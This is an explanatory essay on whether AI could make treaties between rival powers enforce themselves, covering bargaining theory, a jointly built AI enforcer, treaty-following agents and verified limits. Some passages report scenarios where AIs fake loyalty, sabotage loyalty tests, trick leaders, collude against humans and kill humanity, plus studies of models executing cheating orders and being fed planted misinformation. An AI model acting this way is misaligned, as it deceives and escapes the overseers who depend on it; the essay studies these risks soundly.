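# Can AI Make Treaties Enforce Themselves? Verification, Commitment and Lasting Agreements After AGI

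## Why rivals break agreements, and what would make one enforce itself

No authority above states can make them keep the treaties they sign. A government that regrets a treaty can cheat in secret or give notice and leave, and the other parties must decide for themselves how to respond. Some recent writing holds that artificial intelligence (AI) could change this. Once AI can do most human work, roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), it might inspect what rival powers are doing, bind them to their promises and respond to a breach on its own. The United States and China could then keep to limits on weapons, or on AI itself, without trusting each other or having a world government.

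Rival states would all save money by disarming together, but they almost never do, because each fears what its neighbors would do once it had disarmed. The speculative essay *Freeing Thucydides* makes the boldest proposal for solving this problem with AI. It argues that the states lack an enforcer they could all trust with force, and that a powerful AI could be one. Other proposals give AI a smaller role. Whether any of them would work depends on why agreements fail, and political science has a fairly exact answer to that question.

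### The bargaining puzzle

Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to adopt whatever settlement it would end in beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they fight anyway and illustrated the problem with two states dividing $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. The result requires states that are not risk-seeking and a prize they can divide,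 whether by splitting territory, paying each other or trading one issue against another. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold.

Arming poses the same puzzle, but more persistently. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states could negotiate the outcome an arms race would give them and save the cost of the race. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016.

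Fearon finds two explanations that hold up. One is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it has reasons to bluff about both. If each side in the $100 example feels sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. Honesty often can't solve this problem. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have told Russia how it planned to win without spoiling the plan, and Russia would have had little reason to believe a mere announcement anyway.

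The other explanation is the commitment problem. A deal can fail even when both sides know everything relevant, because one of them would have reason to break it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace.

Fearon's major example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to prevent an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press its advantage there. Fearon judges that such a promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. He argues that this problem probably made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. In this account, the declining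 side fears the peace it will have to accept later more than any future attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategic territory can all come from the same mechanism, a shift in power that is too large and too fast. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, and a rising state's chance of winning is 40 percent now and will be 70 percent next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 percent of what survives, or 0.48 of the whole. If it waits, the rising state will accept no less than 70 percent of four-fifths, or 0.56, which leaves only 0.44, so the declining state attacks. If it looks far enough ahead, even an offer of the entire prize for this one year would not stop it. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 60 percent, waiting would leave the declining state 0.52 and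 peace would hold. More generally, a patient declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the jump in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. When war destroys a fifth, the declining state fights if the jump is more than 25 percentage points.

The better inspection in the AI proposals would reduce private information, but Powell gives a reason not to expect too much from that alone. As Britain learned more about what Hitler wanted in the late 1930s, it became convinced that no concession it could live with would satisfy him, and war came closer even though uncertainty had fallen.

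The other concern is that AI would make the world change faster, and so make commitment harder. *Freeing Thucydides* grants this, but adds that higher stakes would also raise the pressure to negotiate. Powell's condition supports that reply only in part. In his model, a bigger prize increases the temptation to strike and the savings from peace in the same proportion, so by itself it doesn't make commitment easier or harder. Commitment would be easier if war were more destructive or if power shifted more slowly.

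### Seeing a breach and answering it

Arms-control practitioners divide the job of upholding a treaty into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which everyday talk doesn't distinguish. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data about what a party does, and verification as the political judgment, based on that data, of whether the party is complying. Enforcement is whatever the other parties then do to one that breaks the treaty.

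North Korea shows that monitoring and verification can work well without securing compliance. In 1992 the country declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs. By the IAEA's account, inconsistencies in the evidence suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On April 1, 1993, the agency's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, but years of technical talks brought "no tangible progress," as the IAEA later reported. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It conducted nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009, and Council sanctions followed the tests (International Peace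 Institute, 2010).

The case is less clear than it looks, because the American who negotiated the 1994 freeze with North Korea credited sanctions with helping to bring it about. Roberts (2001) reports this in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, which reviews an earlier warning by Ikle (1960). In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle argued that the risk of being caught will not deter a cheat who expects to come out ahead even when caught. If the injured side only restores the balance that would have existed without the treaty, the cheat gains if the breach goes undetected and loses nothing if it is detected.

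Much of the technical work on AI agreements deals with the steps before enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the concern that states will not limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same, and surveys ways of checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly sets enforcement aside and assumes substantial political will. That is a sensible division of labor, but evidence that data centers can be inspected does not show what would happen after an inspector finds a violation.

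### Three routes to a kept promise

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two powers, A and B, have agreed to a limit, and each now chooses whether to cooperate (keep to it) or defect (break it). All later examples use the payoffs below, with A's listed first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

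A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Perfect inspection does not change this, because B gains by defecting even if it sees A's move before choosing its own. Inspection alone is therefore not enough to make them keep an agreement, and there are three possible sources of what is missing.

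States now mostly rely on fear of future retaliation. If the two powers will meet repeatedly, a defector gains an extra 1 today and then loses 1 in every later round in which the other side refuses to cooperate. The folk theorems of game theory specify how much cooperation this threat can sustain among patient players. In Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, which builds on the same threat, enough monitoring lets a state see cheating at once and respond, so neither side needs to trust the other. They also explain that states rarely accept that much monitoring because inspectors may learn things useful for an attack. Proposals for verified limits on AI that last only while a breach can still be answered also rely on retaliation, and would use AI to make inspection faster and more accurate.

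The threat of retaliation can enforce an agreement only if the betrayed side survives to retaliate. Repeated encounters would not help Fearon's gunslingers, because a man shot dead from behind cannot retaliate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see a similar danger in AI. They ask what would hold the United States to a promise to leave other countries alone if its AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. Reputation and foreign disapproval would count for much less, since such a state might outgrow the international system. They doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, and they think restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals share that doubt. Still, repeated dealings are least able to enforce an agreement when one side has such an advantage, which is when enforcement would matter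 most.

An outside enforcer works by changing the payoffs. If every defector is fined 2, a lone defector ends with 1 and mutual defectors with −1 each, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 has this effect, provided the players expect to be fined. Courts and police enforce contracts this way inside a country, but rival great powers have never had an equivalent they would trust. The joint AI enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides*, which the powers would build together and arm, would give them one.

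The remaining route is a device that removes the option to defect. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the general tactic as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, so he really will not go higher. The bet penalizes paying more but does not make it impossible. Schelling noted that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer, so a commitment like this lasts only until the people who can cancel it agree to do so.

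In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides also have to bind themselves, or one has to make its commitment conditional on the other's. If only A gives up the power to defect, B can defect and get 3, leaving A with 0. A device that can bind a state to a promise can also bind it to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitment dual-use for this reason, with extortion and brinkmanship among the possible results.

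Several AI proposals aim to make agreements hard or impossible to break. Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed treaty-following AI in 2025. Under the definition quoted in *Mind The Gap* (2026), these agents generally obey their principals but refuse actions that would violate a designated treaty. A state that relied on such agents for its work would have nobody to carry out a violation. Patell and Guest's "foreclosure guarantees" would go further and make it very hard or impossible for a dominant state to use its AI to destroy rivals. On a far smaller scale, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi built the framework in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which requires an AI agent to supply a machine-checkable proof that an operation respects the agreed constraints before the operation can run, so the parties need not inspect or trust each other's agents. This can work in software because the system controls every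 operation an agent requests of it, but no system has that control over a government.

Most proposals combine more than one route to a self-enforcing agreement. A joint enforcer that can fine a superpower must also be one that the superpower can't switch off, so its founders need a binding device on the day they hand over their weapons. A state with treaty-following agents could retrain them or secretly run others, and proposals usually rely on retaliation to discourage that.

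### What "self-enforcing" means

Economists use "self-enforcing" in a strict sense. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) defines such an agreement as one that lasts only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing than ending it. No third party rules on violations or assesses damages. The parties judge violations for themselves, and the injured side's only recourse is to end the deal. Fearon uses the term similarly: a peaceful division is self-enforcing when neither state could do better by attacking. If the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no such division exists.

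By that standard, a treaty policed by a powerful machine is not self-enforcing. The machine is the third party that Telser's definition excludes. It decides what counts as a breach and imposes the penalty, so a state may go on complying long after it has stopped wanting to. The arrangement as a whole is still self-enforcing if each power would at every point choose to keep the machine in charge, but it then depends on the same shifting incentives as any treaty. If the powers could not remove the machine even when they wanted to, the agreement may hold very well, but it would bind them as a law binds people who can never repeal it. A strictly self-enforcing treaty lasts only while states have an incentive to keep it, whereas a policed one depends on whether the machine is reliable and whether rivals would ever agree to switch it on.

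Critics fear that a machine able to catch every breach would have to watch everyone, including private citizens. They also fear that an unbreakable order would be impossible to change. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that such a settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties agreed to it.

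## The case for an AI enforcer built jointly by rivals

Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if they had a sheriff, and the most ambitious proposal is for rival powers to build one. The proposal comes from *Freeing Thucydides*, a short 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The post credits the central idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap," the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one.

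The author thinks competition for control of the future could plausibly end in one of two ways. AGI might let one actor outgrow and dominate all the others. If that doesn't happen and nobody can tell who would win, every power would do better to have AIs negotiate a settlement. Each would give up its hard power, the ability to coerce others by force, in return for the best terms it could get. Either way, a single body ends up holding the world's hard power. An AI in that position could hold it indefinitely, because it wouldn't die and would face no outside rival. The author thinks people underrate the negotiated route because states have not historically acted that way.

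The United States and the European Union are partial precedents, though less encouraging than they sound. The American states handed their hard power to a federal government, but eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and it took a civil war to bring them back. EU members gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation, but the EU has no army that could hold a member in, and Britain left in 2020.

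In the post, the enforcer detects and punishes defection, and it also receives each side's private information and checks it safely. Checking private information matters because secrecy can block a deal even when nobody plans to cheat. In principle, Japan in 1904 could have shown its war plan to such a machine, which would have told Russia only how the war was likely to go. The author gives the role to an AI because it could plausibly come with "strong guarantees of following a specific set of rules" and of keeping to them indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

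### Two conditions

The plan works if AIs can construct the deal and if humans trust the AIs. Humans don't have to follow the details.

Governments might forbid their AIs to bargain. The author doubts such a ban would last, because leaders could negotiate directly or deploy other AIs. A country could make the ban last only by binding itself in advance with the same commitment technology that the deal would use.

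The author is even less worried about AIs with opposed goals. Suppose two AIs each want the whole world, one of them would win a war 60 percent of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the world's value. Fighting is then worth 0.48 of the world to the stronger AI and 0.32 to the weaker. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.60 and 0.40, so both prefer it to war. Only agents that value each other's losses for their own sake might refuse, and the author finds such agents contrived. But the loser of the lottery would have a strong reason to fight afterwards, so the lottery needs an enforcer too.

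Information is the harder problem, because inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not by itself reveal how the model will behave. One side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor, and every tool for checking the model would itself need checking. The author replies that superhuman AIs would have tools that human diplomats never had, such as jointly training a successor, inspecting each other's weights, or holding weights in joint custody, presumably so that neither side could alter the model alone. It is doubtful that such checks can establish how a model will behave, but the author thinks a deal needs only enough verification to be better than the alternative.

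That reply is stronger than it may look. In Fearon's $100 example, an even split is worth $50 to each side and war is worth $30. If a rigged enforcer would give everything to the rival, a government that cares only about the expected sum should still sign as long as it puts the chance of rigging below 40 percent. If rigging would also take another $100 that the government already had, the limit falls to about 13 percent. The government would also have to estimate the chance of rigging for a machine that may be far more capable than its inspectors.

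The author thinks human trust is a smaller obstacle. Militaries and economies will already run largely on AI, so leaders will depend every day on the systems that negotiate the deal and explain it to them. Those systems may also enforce it. The enforcer might not even need superhuman intelligence, since "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice" if the alternatives were dire.

The author expects small agreements to come first and lead to comprehensive ones, perhaps very fast, rather than a single grand bargain. The reason given is that each power would rather rule out force permanently than face a challenge later. But a state that expects to be much stronger in five years has reason to settle minor matters now and leave the big ones open, unless the terms already reflect its future strength. Such terms may be hard to agree on, because rivals often disagree about who is rising and how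 fast.

The author also does not promise a good outcome. The AIs might serve the politicians in charge rather than their countries. A few rulers could then take everything from everyone else and make that permanent.

### Older versions of the idea

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life, a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security.

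Bostrom also imagined a singleton with no enforcer above everyone else. Agents could follow a moral code that requires them to favor one another over outsiders. Once enough agents followed it and could monitor and enforce compliance, the rest would gain by joining. This arrangement is much closer to Telser's self-enforcing agreement than an armed machine is.

Bostrom thought a singleton could solve problems, such as arms races, that separate powers may be unable to solve. He also thought it would be dangerous, because nothing outside it could correct it. Today a badly run state loses ground to its competitors, some of its people emigrate, and better-run countries give reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no competitors, and its people would have nowhere to go. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. A 2020 reader's summary of his later book,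 *Superintelligence*, lists avoiding wars and arms races among the benefits of "unification by treaty" in a world with several superintelligences.

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addressed the objection that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow AI, as critics said it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper examined how the two cases differ, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) spelled out some of the differences. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of only a few months could put a country many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. States would therefore gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but the AI treaty would be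 harder to enforce, because a state that cheated successfully might become strong enough to withstand sanctions.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems could enforce safety rules on later ones. They had in mind systems that had already given some powers a decisive advantage, so the winners would be policing everyone else. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes that rivals build an enforcer together before any of them has won, which is more difficult.

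### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

The fullest account of how rivals might install such an enforcer is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story with two endings. In both, the United States and China hand enforcement of their peace to an AI called Consensus-1, which their superintelligences design together. The reasoning is that anyone who can reliably train a superintelligence to follow its developer's rules can also train one to follow a treaty.

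Moving from two national AIs to a shared one is the risky part, because the side that disarms first is at the other's mercy. *AI 2027* deals with this by having both countries gradually replace their chips, at the same pace, with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. A country that defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete must fight both its rival and the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI. It can hide a few data centers, but once most of its machines run the new AI, that AI is bound to search for the hidden ones. This gives little protection at the start, when each country still controls nearly all of its own machines, so the parties would have to rely on ordinary deterrence during that period.

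In both endings, the device works but betrays people who relied on it. In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend. They would rather share the future than fight over it, so they build Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between them. Consensus-1 wipes out humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030.

The "slowdown" ending is better for Americans. Their AI is loyal, but China's secretly offers to betray its own government. The two AIs draft a decoy peace treaty whose enforcement machinery also enforces their private bargain. The White House learns about the whole arrangement, while Beijing learns only about the peace treaty. Around 2030 a drone-assisted coup removes China's leaders, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

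Before that deal, American diplomats in the story warn their Chinese counterparts that China's AI is probably faking its loyalty, and offer tests that China can run in its own data centers. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans then suggest that the AI may have sabotaged the tests, since it has long run security at those data centers, and the talks go nowhere. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges this kind of regress but expects that AIs could get past it, as they do in the story, although the humans who depend on them do not.

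*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario written with the same team, has more companies in the race and again leads to Consensus-1. Its author says the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, though even they are not entirely confident that they have built the agreement into its goals. He says many world leaders trust it mistakenly, because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, the AIs can easily trick them, and they have few options besides war. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year, and at first the powers must shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing and accept mass surveillance. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he couldn't tell whether that reflected something real or his own lack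 of imagination.

Stories can't show that any of this would happen, and Kokotajlo and colleagues present theirs as a forecast, not a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the same group recommended a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. But the stories expose a gap in the argument. *Freeing Thucydides* requires that humans trust the AIs, and predicts that they will as leaders grow used to relying on them. In *AI 2027* China's leaders come to trust their AI this way, and it ruins them. The argument needs AIs that deserve the trust, and long reliance on a capable system is weak evidence that it does.

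### Would the deal come before the war?

Replies to the post disagreed about how likely such deals are. One commenter thought they were likely if several powers had AGI, and concluded that forecasts that assume endless competition deserve less weight. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Pause at least after unipolarity*, doubted the broader assumption that power must end up in one place. He cited an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that this outcome may seem natural only because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. He also noted that in 1950 Bertrand Russell predicted global war, world government or a collapse in population by 2000. None of the three happened, so a world of rival powers can last longer than clever people expect, although the powers of that period did not have AGI.

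The post also assumes that all the major powers would rather settle than keep competing. Verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," as an analysis in War on the Rocks puts it. Fearon's result supports the assumption where war is costly and neither side has a large advantage in striking first, but it doesn't show that a government confident of winning the AI race would prefer to settle.

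*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that higher stakes will offset some of the damage that faster change does to commitment. In the most serious reply, a commenter objected that higher stakes could instead make the risk of losing intolerable, so that "the situation ends in fire." The commenter thinks the post needs to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the risk of someone taking everything.

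The argument doesn't show that rivals would build the enforcer before one of them became dominant. The author's closest answer is that as one actor approached dominance, the others would feel pressure to negotiate or make threats while they still could, but threats could also start a war. Patell and Guest warn that if rivals see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the dominance they fear is technically impossible. By Powell's condition, a patient state that expects its rival's chance of winning to jump by 50 percentage points will attack now unless war would destroy at least a third of everything at stake. A working enforcer would remove the reason to attack, but only if it existed, and the state that feared the shift trusted it, before the shift happened. The author doesn't know when AI-enforced settlements would become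 feasible, and accepts that one actor may gain a decisive advantage first.

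## The case for national AI agents that refuse to breach treaties

A joint enforcer works only if rivals will trust one machine to use force. Treaty-following AI is a more modest proposal, in which each state keeps its own AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision) but builds them to refuse anything that a chosen treaty forbids. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) give the fullest version in *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

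The idea adapts a proposal about domestic law from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argued that agents able to do expert computer work should be loyal to their users but refuse to break the law. The case is strongest for agents that work for governments. Human officials who break the law risk prison and disgrace, but an AI agent doesn't fear either by default. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants at the Cambridge workshop disputed that liability would deter governments' AI agents less than it deters human officials.

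### From order to refusal

Treaty-following AI has a technical part, the agent, and a legal part, the "AI-guiding treaty". The agent is an AI model plus the tools and software that let it act. The treaty is the text the agent must respect, plus any bodies that text sets up, such as a tribunal. Only states are parties to it. The agent has no legal duties, but its builders use the treaty to limit what it may do, much as some AI companies train their models to follow a written constitution. Because agents can consult very long documents, the treaty could set separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables and close likely loopholes in advance, if diplomats could agree on that much text.

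Suppose a treaty bars each side's AI agents from infiltrating the other's power grid. An intelligence agency orders its AI agent to find out how fast the rival could restore electricity after a storm. That goal is lawful, but the quickest method is to log in to a grid operator's network with a stolen password.

In the simplest design that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent reasons through the problem in writing before it acts. It notes that the login might fall under the ban and considers whether "infiltrating" covers reading files without changing anything. If the treaty's text doesn't settle this, the agent consults the tribunal's rulings or related international law and ranks the possible readings. It then estimates the chance that the login would be a breach and compares it with the risk the treaty tolerates. If the treaty allows 5 percent and the agent's estimate is 60 percent,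 it refuses, and might offer to work from published repair records instead. If ordered to shut down the grid, the agent would have refused at the outset, because the goal itself is illegal.

A full legal analysis of every step would use too much computing power. Agents might therefore analyze only doubtful cases, reuse earlier answers or consult a specialized legal agent.

*Mind The Gap*, which includes this proposal in a survey of eleven frameworks, objects that legal definitions of AI agents mistake text prediction for deliberation. It argues that an agent's instructions, its permissions and the code around it actually govern its behavior. If the agent reliably refuses, it matters little whether prediction counts as deliberation. But the state controls the surrounding code, which is a serious weakness in the proposal. The state could falsely tell the agent that the grid operator had supplied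 the password for a joint exercise. It could also divide the job among several agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that each agent might then find its own part lawful, even while recognizing that the whole was not.

### Why a state would want agents that can refuse

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that AI agents that obey every order would make a government's promises less credible, though the government might prefer them. A loyal agent indifferent to law could break a treaty without being told to, because it judged that the breach would help its government. Other states would struggle to tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume it had. Even a government that meant to keep its word could not easily prove it. Human officials offer some reassurance, since they sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press.

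The article cites *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that machines are more compliant. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by over-reporting. About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Honesty fell to about 75 percent among those who specified what the machine should report for each roll, about half among those who picked example data to train it on, and about 15 percent among those who set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit." A second study let people choose whether to delegate and found much the same among those who did.

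The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to 975 human agents and to AI models. They repeated the comparison with a task where participants could under-report earnings to avoid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the orders to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax task.

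This supports the worry about obedience better than the worry that people will ask machines to do worse things. With ordinary-language instructions, people did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans in the die game, and the difference in the tax task was small. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, and cheating for a few cents is very different from breaking a treaty. The experiments also did not test whether an agent would commit a breach nobody had requested.

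The attempts to stop the cheating are more relevant. In the die game, any of the warnings usually made GPT-4 honest. The other three models usually went on cheating unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was not enough for them. That favors precise treaty clauses over broad appeals to international law. Unfortunately, the ban worked best in the user's instructions, and under a treaty the user is the government that might want to remove it.

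Cullen O'Keefe earlier made a similar argument about promises that parties make before AGI and must keep after it. In his example, two AI firms agree to share their future profits if both take certain safety measures. One firm's agent, built to enrich the firm's shareholders, could create a second agent that secretly earns money and mails them checks. The money might never pass through the firm, so the other firm would have trouble claiming a share even if it discovered the scheme. The agent might also corrupt the legal process. Fearing this, the other firm would probably not sign. O'Keefe proposed that both firms use only law-following agents, tell the agents that the deal is binding, and let a neutral inspector sworn to confidentiality check them. He didn't think this would be foolproof. States would be in a weaker position than his firms, which can at least turn to courts.

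Maas and Olasunkanmi also think that limits built into the agents could allow less intrusive human inspection, easing the transparency–security trade-off, in which proving compliance exposes secrets. They add that agents bound by a treaty could make a promise to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable. Without such agents, a state that is behind in AI has little reason to rely on that promise if the leader may soon be too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

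Sharing benefits would require much more of the agents than the proposal's name suggests. An agent that only refuses illegal orders can't make a government pay, because the government can break its promise by never ordering the payment. The proposal does allow that a treaty could compel actions as well as forbid them. But agents that send money abroad against their government's wishes would have power over the budget, and few governments would accept that as readily as agents that sometimes refuse orders.

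### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, agents would apply the rules that international lawyers already use, which are set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These rules give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and they take account of how the parties have applied the treaty since. A state could exploit that last rule by flooding the internet with false accounts of what the parties have done. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the pro-Russian Pravda network, which produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose letting agents consult only authenticated records.

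Honest disagreement is harder to remove. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of an unclear clause, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the client. The authors doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored national interests when reading unclear clauses, so the two sides' agents might follow somewhat different interpretations of the same treaty. They suggest that parties could tolerate minor differences. In the power-grid example, though, one state's agents might read the other's files while the second state's agents refrained from doing the same, and the second state would be unlikely to consider that difference minor.

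For such cases they propose a human tribunal with authority over the treaty's meaning. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, giving agents precedents to follow. But its rulings might drift from what the parties had agreed to, and states might then withdraw. O'Keefe's deal between firms had a simpler rule, which resolved any ambiguity in favor of tighter limits on the agents. In a treaty, this rule would treat both sides alike, but their agents would refuse some lawful orders. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe how a weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger allied troops. A military worried about this will want an override, which would also let it order a breach.

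The agents must also be competent in international law. In one experiment, AI-written arguments were entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law, and earned average to superior scores. Judges praised how the arguments were organized but found the legal analysis weak. In another experiment, models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used that method themselves. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why it acted. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could instead test agents until both sides accept their conclusions, but this helps only if agents behave the same way after the tests. In 2025 they judged existing agents too unreliable for the scheme and intended it for more capable successors.

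### Agents outside the treaty

The article focuses on agents that states deploy. If the treaty covered only some departments, a government could send forbidden work to another department. If it covered every department, the government could use a private company. The article suggests that the treaty could require domestic laws binding private agents, or make each state responsible for any agent operating from its territory. States could also deploy treaty-following agents to police the private ones.

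A covered agent might reason that the ban doesn't apply to it, because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor an official state body. Maas and Olasunkanmi would close this gap by naming the covered agents in the treaty and stating that their acts count as acts of the state. They think existing law on state responsibility can support this without making AI a legal person.

None of this stops a government from secretly running an agent with no treaty limits, or from retraining one that has them. The paper acknowledges that its scheme creates new verification problems while solving an old one. To detect hidden agents, it relies on espionage and analysis of electricity use, which make data centers hard to conceal. To detect retraining, inspectors could check that the model running in a data center still matches the approved version. Agents might also have to connect regularly to a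 certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent AI.

New generations of models are a bigger problem, because a government will want to replace its agents whenever better ones appear. A treaty could require agents that do AI research to build only treaty-following successors. The authors suspect that this would take more network access and authority than most states would grant, and that it would be dangerous if the agents were misaligned. They don't settle this question, or the question of when a state should be allowed to withdraw. Both matter for a promise meant to outlast a shift in power, since a state that could lawfully leave and retrain its agents would be bound only until it chose to leave.

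How soon another state would notice a breach depends on what the treaty covers. A missed payment would be obvious, and a cyberattack would be visible, though its source might not be. But a government could break a ban on using agents to automate AI research inside its own network for a long time before anyone outside knew. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call for verifying that agents will disobey illegal orders before governments entrust them with power. A state can verify this much more easily in its own agents than in a rival's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a rival might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

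The proposal could let inspectors examine each site less closely, but they would still have to find just as many sites. An inspector who can confirm that a data center runs the approved model doesn't need to read the orders the model receives, so a government could keep its operations secret. To confirm that no other agents exist, however, inspectors would need to know about every large group of machines that could run them.

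Even so, a treaty built into agents can work even if a breach remains possible. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state always gains 1 by defecting, so it will cooperate if evasion would lower its payoff by more than 1. A government that already depended on covered agents might well face a loss that large, because it would have to build a second workforce in secret. But if a small hidden project could win a decisive lead, the gain would be far larger than 1, and the loss from hiding the project might be small by comparison.

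## The case for verified limits that last only while a breach can be answered

A hidden project threatens the other side only if it can get decisively ahead before anyone finds it and responds. Because neither a treaty nor a machine can rule out a breach, some proposals focus on keeping that response possible. They treat limits on AI as ordinary arms control, in which each side inspects the other, stays able to restart its own program, and complies as long as it expects cheating to leave it worse off.

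The most detailed of these proposals is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose capping the scale of AI training and tracking chips to verify the caps. They believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

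### A pause with an end date

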